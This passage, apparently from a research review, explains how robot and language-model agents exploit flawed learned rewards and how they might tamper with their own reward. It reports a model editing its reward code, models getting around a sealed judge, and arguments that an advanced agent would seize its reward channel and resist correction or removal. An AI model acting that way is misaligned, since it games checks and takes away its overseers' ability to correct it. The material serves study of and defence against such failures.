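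Changing the task reward was more direct. When the reward counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent still reached the oracle, though less often. But the researchers wrote this version after seeing the trick.

What an agent has copied may also affect which flaws it exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project in which agents first copied videos of people playing Minecraft and then earned rewards for obtaining items. A quirk of the game let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the agent was rewarded even though the item was useless. An agent that had copied a broad range of play learned this trick and failed to get as far as making a pickaxe. An agent that had gone on to copy only the first few minutes of games, when people consistently make basic tools, avoided this problem. The researchers suspected that its stronger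 habit of crafting properly had protected it.

### A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer

In NetHack, the task reward was wrong, and a learned bonus helped the agent exploit it. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues studied errors in the learned reward itself. They trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks. One was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The other was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lay nearby. In a wrong-object failure, the arm pulls the upper drawer further out or stacks the decoy instead of completing its task.

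Luo and colleagues used two frozen reward models. One was RoboReward-8B, from Lee and colleagues. The other, from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video.

Training on the drawer task began from the supervised policy with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures, and each run gave the arm 5,040 practice attempts. Control runs differed only in the reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened according to the simulator. Luo and colleagues then tested each trained policy 512 times and took the outcomes from the simulator's record, which the reward models never see. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

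| Reward during training | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, including its progress scores | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all 11 runs that used a learned reward. The difference of about 9 points between Robometer and true completion is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), and Luo and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated the comparison with three new runs for each reward. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra mistakes.

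The success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, so an engineer who tracked only that would have concluded that training was working. Plotting the robot's own score beside its true success rate, as Schaffer and colleagues plan to do, would not have revealed a problem either, because both rose.

To find out where the mistakes came from, Luo and colleagues compared rollouts before and after training from identical starting conditions, using another starting policy and a different cabinet layout. Across 2,560 comparisons, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The arm had learned to open drawers, including the wrong one, rather than to switch from the right drawer to the wrong one.

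The same thing happened on a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran their simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 attempts for each kind of policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer as the reward, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures runs from about 4 to 25 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

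These results cover only two tasks, and only the drawer task was tested on hardware. Each policy was trained for a single task, so a general vision-language-action model might behave differently. The scenes also made the mistake easy, with a drawer left partly open or a decoy beside the target. In separate, simpler experiments, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the policy. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings.

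### Why successes and mistakes increase together

A short calculation explains the pattern. It uses KL-regularised training, a common method that rewards high scores but penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy maximises:

(average reward) − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. If p₀ is the starting probability of a rollout, p its new probability and r its reward, the quantity to maximise is:

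Σ p·r − β·Σ p·log(p/p₀)

Each sum covers all possible rollouts. At the maximum, it must be impossible to gain by moving a little probability from one rollout to another. The benefit of adding a little probability must therefore be the same for every rollout:

r − β·( log(p/p₀) + 1 ) = a constant

Solving this for p gives:

p = p₀ · exp(r/β) / Z

Training thus multiplies the probability of every rollout by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for the drawer task, starting from the real success and failure rates and using illustrative scores and a β of 0.5.

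| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.697 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.572 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 45% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while attempts in which the arm achieved little become less common. If the reward model had given wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.2 as well, the final shares would have been 36%, 11% and 53%.

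The illustrative scores are close to the real ones. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Its overall average was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. After training on Robometer, the shares of successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures were about 27%, 25% and 48%. The close match is partly luck, because the value of β in the table is invented.

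The calculation also gives a general rule for gentle training, in which β is large. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of an outcome changes to roughly:

new share ≈ old share × [ 1 + (average score of the outcome − average score of all rollouts) / β ]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the policy's average. In the table that average is about 0.36, so a wrong-drawer failure that scores 0.7 will become more common, even though it scores no higher than a success.

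With stronger training, small differences between the highest scores matter more. Luo and colleagues' other starting policy succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts and pulled the wrong drawer in 16.6%. Robometer gave the successes an average score of 0.63 and the wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.70. If every rollout received the average score for its outcome, the formula with β at 0.02 would raise wrong-drawer failures to 96% and reduce successes to 4%.

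Something similar happened in two of the simpler experiments. In one, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 10 to 4. An engineer would at least see from the falling success rate that something was wrong, but the milder case is harder to notice.

Luo and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured changes in 26 of the simpler settings. The rank correlation was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. They set β for each prediction from the amount by which training had raised the reward, so the predictions relied partly on the training results. The formula is also less exact when training changes the whole policy, because the formula can only shift probability among behaviours the policy already produces, whereas training can create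 new ones. For the Robometer runs on the drawer task, the formula predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured rise averaged 10.2 points over all eight runs.

### Why accuracy checks missed the problem

Engineers often test a reward model by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On rollouts from the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

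The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer distinguished from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall figure would still have been 0.76. A reward model looks accurate when its arm usually fails by waving about or missing the handle, because those failures are easy to recognise.

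Luo and colleagues also tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, by keeping the videos of the drawer task and changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so the model detected that the videos showed a different task. With "open the top drawer", it still gave a higher average score to rollouts that opened the middle drawer (0.75) than to those that pulled the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

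Liang and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by training Robometer on some videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with the correct progress score set to zero. But their collection contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, so two tasks picked from it probably differ in much more than which of two neighbouring drawers the robot opens. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

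#### Low error and high regret

There is also a theoretical reason to distrust accuracy measured before training. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), whose *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model with low prediction error need not lead to low regret. Regret is the amount of true reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy:

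regret = J(best policy) − J(trained policy)

J is the average true reward that a policy earns.

An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose an engineer tests a reward model on 1,000 recorded attempts at the middle drawer:

| Outcome | Attempts | True reward | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 300 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing opens | 699 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper drawer opens | 1 | 0 | 1 |

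The average error is only (300 × 0.1 + 1 × 1)/1,000, or about 0.03, but a policy that maximises the score will always open the upper drawer. It earns a true reward of 0 where the best policy earns 1, so its regret is as high as possible.

A penalty for leaving the starting policy helps only if it is strong enough. The formula raises the share of upper-drawer openings from 0.1% to 0.3% when β is 0.5, but to about 99% when β is 0.01. The measured error is a useful guide only while the new policy behaves much like the one that produced the recordings.

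Staying close to the starting policy offers less protection when the mistake is already common. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, one rollout in seven was a wrong-drawer failure before training. These failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping earlier would have meant fewer of them but also a smaller gain in success.

### A test to run before training

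If an outcome grows when it scores above average, engineers can check for trouble in advance. Luo and colleagues propose the following test:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

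On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other rollout, so its reward is compared with the average across all rollouts. Robometer's average reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, while RoboReward-8B's was 0.95 and 0.79. Both models therefore failed the test, and using either one made wrong-drawer failures more common.

The stacking task needs a different comparison. There the starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, and what mattered was which of these scored higher. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of two positions, at least when the decoy was almost the same red as the target. Luo and colleagues used this to predict the outcome of three arrangements before training:

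| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted to increase? | Decoy stacked, before | Decoy stacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the mistake, so the task was learnable. In the other two, policies trained with the same flawed reward model succeeded more than 80% of the time. Whether a reward model is safe to use can therefore depend on the policy and the scene as well as on the model.

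The test was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies in which training could change the whole policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It used between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label a real robot's rollouts by watching the videos. Robometer also failed the test on a real robot, with an average of 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall.

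The test also predicted the later change in wrong-drawer failures better than the AUROC did. Across the simpler drawer experiments with Robometer, that change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between a wrong-drawer failure's average score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

But people can label a failure only if they have thought of it and the starting policy sometimes produces it. The test would probably have missed the hallucinated oracle. An untrained NetHack agent would almost never survive long enough to eat a yellow mold and then meet a monster that looked like the oracle, so a few hundred games would have contained nothing to label.

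### Repairing the reward

When a reward model fails the test, one remedy is to train a classifier for the specific task. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used its outputs as the reward. Starting from the second policy, success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so the general-purpose model added no measurable benefit. However, people or a simulator must label attempts for every new task, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

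Luo and colleagues' other remedy needs no labels. It changes what the reward model sees:

1. After a rollout, a program goes back to the simulator's record of each moment that the reward model would normally see.
2. It puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started. For the drawer task, these objects are the upper and lower drawers.
3. It renders new images of the altered scene and gives them to the same frozen reward model.

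An arm that has pulled only the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. After training on these scores, the arm's success rate had risen by 14.1 points and its wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, the arm stopped stacking the decoy altogether, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, down from 24.2%.

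To test whether the new images alone explained the improvement, Luo and colleagues rendered the scenes again without moving anything back. The mistakes increased as before. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. This rule failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training with it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

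The method works only where a computer can rebuild the scene, so the robot has to practice in simulation. The program must also identify which objects the instruction refers to, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the kitchen".

Hiding the other objects also hides any damage to them. If the arm opens both the middle and upper drawers, the altered images show only the middle one open, and the rollout can earn a full score. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training on the altered images did no more harm than training on true completion, which also ignores the upper drawer. But if a robot knocked a glass off the cabinet while opening the right drawer, the images given to the reward model would still show the glass standing.

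## Whether an agent can corrupt the source of its own reward

The *CriticHack* experiments used frozen reward models that the arm could not reach. A robot in ordinary use may lack both protections, and lacking either can lead to reward drift. If its reward model keeps learning from the robot's own attempts, the model's mistakes can reinforce themselves without any interference from the robot. If the robot can touch the camera or the computer that calculates the score, it can raise its reward without getting better at the task.

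### A judge that learns from its own verdicts

There is a good reason to keep training a judge. As a robot improves, it stops making crude mistakes and starts making subtler ones. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, point out that a judge trained on earlier behaviour may stay accurate on old failures and miss the new ones. Fresh labels from people cost time, so an engineer may be tempted to use the judge's own verdicts instead. Practice then becomes a loop:

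1. The robot attempts the task, and the judge accepts or rejects each attempt.
2. The policy trains on these verdicts, which makes accepted behaviour more common.
3. The judge trains on the same attempts, with its own verdicts as the correct answers.
4. The new policy and the new judge begin the next round.

At no point does anyone look at the drawer. Suppose the judge is almost undecided about two kinds of failure. It accepts 55% of attempts that open the upper drawer instead of the middle one, and 45% of attempts that leave the middle drawer half open. In each round, it scores every video three times, takes the majority verdict as the label, and trains until its acceptance rate matches the labels. If it accepts an attempt with probability p, the chance of at least two acceptances out of three is:

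new p = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Round | Accepts the upper drawer | Accepts a half-open middle drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% |
| 6 | 92% | 8% |

A frozen judge would have stayed at 55% and 45%. Meanwhile, the arm earns more and more reward for opening the upper drawer, so it probably opens that drawer more often, which gives the judge more examples to mislabel.

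The last column shows a case where self-training helps. The judge leaned slightly towards the right answer on half-open drawers, and six rounds made it reliable. Self-training strengthens the judge's initial leaning, so it helps only where that leaning is usually right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that training a language model on majority-vote rewards drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

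### Language models that improve and then collapse

The clearest measurements of this loop come from language models. None of these experiments involved a body, and the models produced only text.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, then repeated the process with the improved model. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test had risen from about 10% to 20%, and its scores agreed slightly better with people's rankings. However, its answers had become more than twice as long, and another language model judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for long answers that both models share. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the model's own scoring would eventually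 go wrong.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model for much longer. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and earned a reward of 1 for every solution that agreed with the most common answer. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results of a model trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, it improved about as fast as that model for 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy on new problems then fell sharply, just as its self-assigned reward jumped. After the collapse, it responded to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

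Giving the same answer to every question was the easiest way to score well, because the reward depended on the model agreeing with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model's working contained the correct result both times, but it gave 0 as its final answer to each question and received full reward.

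Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, which needed only 1% of the data. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable and worked about as well as updating them. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. This avoided the collapse through three passes over the data.

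A second judge is a less reliable remedy than it seems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's pass rate with its judge rose from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the same wrong answers. These failures do not mean self-training always collapses. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites results on both sides and describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

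### What has happened on robots

The nearest case in robotics is *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote and revised control programs for robots. In one simulated experiment, the models received no outside verdicts and had to build their own success detectors. One model tested its detector on sixteen attempts, but the three failures involved no movement, so the test could not show whether the detector would recognise an object that had moved to the wrong place. The detector later reported 699 successes, 91% of which were false. Because a reported success also ended the attempt, the robot stopped without trying another grasp in 637 cases.

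The model saved the detector's verdict as a fact, and every later session started with it. That run succeeded in 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but no such detector. The false successes are direct evidence of harm, but the size of that harm is less certain because Wang and colleagues found that identical runs often ended with very different results. This failure also differed from the collapse Shafayat and colleagues reported, because the detector was faulty from the start and the loop preserved its error instead of enlarging it.

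In *PlayWorld* (2026), robot policies practised inside a learned video model that predicted what the robot's cameras would see. Practice in a good model raised success rates on physical robots by up to 65%. But in a weaker model, trained only on human demonstrations, the policies exploited failures that the model did not detect, and their success on the real robot fell. The video model did not learn from its own predictions during this practice, so this is another example of a policy exploiting a fixed model.

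None of these robot experiments measured a judge getting worse round after round by learning from its own verdicts, perhaps because few robots have practised for enough rounds. Luo and colleagues note in their survey that existing studies cover only a few rounds, tasks or configurations, and that none follows interacting failures through a long deployment. Some robot loops also bring in outside labels before an error can build up. *VLAW* (2026), for example, first tuned its reward model on real successes and failures because the untrained model was too inaccurate.

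A milder form of self-serving evaluation appeared in Wang and colleagues' experiments with physical robots. The robots had to reset the scene between attempts, so they partly chose their own test conditions, although an outside evaluator judged the results. Practice ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs reached that point, but only one of the resulting policies then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person set up, and two succeeded in only four. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of one robot's 64 practice attempts started with the block turned more than 90 degrees from its target, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. The practice score would therefore have been too high even with a perfect evaluator.

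### Keeping the evaluation independent

In their survey, Luo and colleagues recommend recording which version of the judge labelled each example, so that engineers can trace the damage from a mistaken verdict. They also recommend keeping a separate source of verdicts that no update can rewrite, such as held-out physical trials, a dedicated sensor, raw measurements that the system cannot alter, or a person. When the judge needs to change, they suggest freezing it during each policy update, testing it against current outcomes, revising it, and then relabelling the stored data.

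In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and a judge that develop together may agree more and more while the robot's real performance falls. They add that a judge with a different name is not necessarily independent, since it may rely on the same camera images as the policy. A hidden test also loses its independence once engineers use its scores to decide what to train next, so Han and colleagues recommend saving one test until all such decisions are final.

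*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied part of this advice to real two-armed robots. Language models first wrote a program to check success at each task, using a few minutes of labelled successes and failures. The program for fastening a zip tie was then tested on a separate set of labelled images, and the models could not train on these images or change how the test was scored. The finished program used two camera views, because in a single view a loose strap might appear to pass through the head. For inserting a pin, the program combined the camera image with the gripper's height and an estimate of force.

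Xiao and colleagues locked the checking programs after people had reviewed them. The models could then rewrite the robots' training code but not the checks, and they developed policies that were highly reliable at several precise tasks. A robot system can therefore improve a great deal even when it cannot edit the programs that evaluate it. We don't know how much the lock mattered, because the researchers did not test the same models with checks they could edit.

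An agent can also manipulate the inputs to a locked program. Luo and colleagues' survey gives the example of a robot that moves the camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau took this possibility to its limit in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program it to change anything the agent observes:

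o = d(w)

Here w is what the world would have shown the agent, d is the program the agent chose, and o is what it actually observes. For a robot arm, the box would be like a screen in front of the camera that could display any picture, including one of an open drawer.

Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent weighs every computable world that fits its experience and plans accordingly. They argued, without full proofs, that three of the four would use the box.

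| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | The reward is part of what it observes, so the box can always show the maximum. |
| A goal | Yes | The box can show the goal being reached. |
| Correct predictions | Yes | A picture that never changes is perfectly predictable. |
| Knowledge | Only to find out what it does | A picture the agent chose itself tells it nothing about the world. |

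The goal-seeker's result depends on how Ring and Orseau define a goal. Their agent wants to observe a certain outcome, and the box can supply that observation. An agent whose goal concerned the drawer itself would gain nothing from a picture of it, provided the agent could keep distinguishing the picture from the drawer.

The knowledge-seeker is the closest of the four to a curious robot. It values observations that rule out possible worlds, so deceiving itself would defeat its purpose. This suggests that curiosity may be harder to corrupt than a reward for success, depending on how designers measure curiosity. A robot rewarded for prediction error could fill the screen with unpredictable noise, and one rewarded for learning progress could show itself an endless series of new, learnable patterns. Ring and Orseau's agent avoids this problem because it is an ideal reasoner that already knows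 what its own program will display, whereas a neural network would have to learn the patterns from images.

Their definition also assumes a world without randomness. In a random world, an agent that valued unlikely observations would be drawn to noise. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter corrected this in 2013 by defining knowledge as the expected change in the agent's beliefs. Once the agent has recognised noise as noise, observing more of it does not change those beliefs.

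### Judging the future by today's reward function

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna looked for ways to remove the incentive to tamper in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguished tampering with the reward function, such as editing the program that checks the drawer, from tampering with its inputs, such as taping a photograph over the camera.

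For the first kind, they propose changing how an agent compares plans. An ordinary planner adds up the rewards it expects to receive, including those from a reward function it has altered. Their planner scores every predicted future with the function that is in force now:

ordinary planner: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

current-reward planner: R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

R₁ is the current reward function, R₂ is the reward function that will apply at the next step, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the predicted states. Suppose a robot arm has 100 steps and earns 1 for each step on which the middle drawer is open. It can open the drawer in 40 steps, or spend 5 steps editing the reward program so that the program always returns 1.

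| Plan | Rewards the arm would receive | Score by today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 60 | 60 |
| Edit the program | 95 | 0 |

The ordinary planner edits the program, and the current-reward planner opens the drawer.

The remedy can give the arm a reason to stop anyone from changing its reward function, even designers who want to correct a mistake, because it may predict that a different function would make it stop opening drawers. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions. This agent gains nothing by changing or protecting the function, although it may still alter it by accident.

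Neither version prevents the second kind of tampering. If today's function takes a camera image and returns 1 for an open drawer, it will also return 1 for a good photograph of one. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the image. If an arm taped up the photograph, its beliefs would still include that the drawer was shut, so the function would not return 1. But designers would need to find which of the unlabeled numbers inside a neural network represent "the drawer is shut." The reward that Schaffer and colleagues proposed would remain vulnerable to this tampering because it compares the final camera image with stored images of success.

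Both remedies assume an agent that predicts future states and scores them. Many of today's robot policies don't plan this way. Training makes them more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, so if an arm happened to make the edit and training used the altered score, the arm would learn to make the edit again.

### Whether a capable agent would go after its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would not need to stumble on it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), they imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well:

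- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent can find out which explanation is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the second is right, the reward jumps to 1. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it, if necessary by taking resources that people need. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the consequences would probably be catastrophic.

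Whether the test is worth trying depends heavily on the agent's horizon. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step from honest work, and the test takes ten steps, during which it earns nothing if the first explanation is right. With 10,000 steps ahead, the agent loses 6 points if the test fails and gains 4,000 if it works, so the test is worth trying even if the agent gives the second explanation a probability of only 0.15%. With 20 steps ahead, the gain is only 8 points, and the probability would have to be above 43%.

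The argument makes several other assumptions. The agent must think of the second explanation and have no strong built-in preference for the first. It must also plan rationally to resolve its uncertainty, lose little by running the test, and be able to overcome the people who would stop it. Designers may be able to make one of these assumptions false. An agent that cares only about the next few steps has less to gain, and one that defers to a mentor when it is unsure may never run the test. The greatest uncertainty is whether training would produce an agent that plans to maximise its reward.

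### Reward as a cause of behaviour, not its aim

Alex Turner disputes that assumption in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). His argument concerns the usual training of neural networks, in which a simple update has the form:

change in the policy = α × R × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

R is the reward and α is the size of the update. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action the policy has already taken. Nothing in the formula gives the policy a desire for reward, or even a representation of it. If a robot arm is rewarded for opening drawers, training strengthens whatever in the network led to that action. The resulting network might seek open drawers, pull brass handles, or have no aim at all.

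On this view, an arm that has never covered its camera has received no reinforcement for doing so. An intelligent agent might even avoid covering the camera if it wanted open drawers and understood that false rewards would train it to want something else, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug while knowing that it would feel good.

Turner's argument does not rule out agents that seek reward. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does so by definition, as does any system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. His argument also depends on what happens during training. If a robot arm covers its camera by chance even once in 10,000 attempts and earns a high reward, the training update strengthens that action too. Curiosity makes such accidents more likely, because a novelty bonus gives the agent a reason to try touching the camera.

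An agent can therefore learn to tamper without wanting reward. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the oracle changed its own observations to collect the task reward, but it may just have repeated a sequence of actions that training had reinforced. If a robot covers its camera, whether it did so from habit or intention matters to its owner mainly for predicting what it will do next. A habit should appear only in situations like those in training, whereas an agent that aims at reward could find new ways to tamper in new situations.

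Language models also provide some evidence of tampering in new situations. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task that was not in its training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. This counts against the idea that only the exact actions reinforced in training will appear later. But the behaviour was rare, the training rewarded related kinds of cheating, and the results do not show whether the model was pursuing reward or had learned a general habit of taking shortcuts.

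For some robots, the dispute matters less, because people tell the system to pursue the score. Xiao and colleagues instructed their language models to achieve a 100% success rate over 50 consecutive episodes, as measured by the checking program. A model that follows this instruction literally has a reason to influence the measurement, whatever goals its training gave it. In Wang and colleagues' simulated experiments, a sealed judge graded the final programs, but some models still got around the seal, for example by reading the shapes of objects from files instead of perceiving them. This gave them information that a real robot would not have, but it did not change the judge.

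A direct test would be to give a trained robot arm its first chance to cover the camera and see whether it does. If the arm covered the camera promptly, without having been reinforced for anything similar, that would be evidence for Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction. If it ignored the camera, that would fit Turner's account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the arm was not capable enough to see the opportunity. The experimenters would therefore first have to show that the arm could work out how the camera affected its reward, for instance by checking that it cleaned the lens when dirt lowered that reward.
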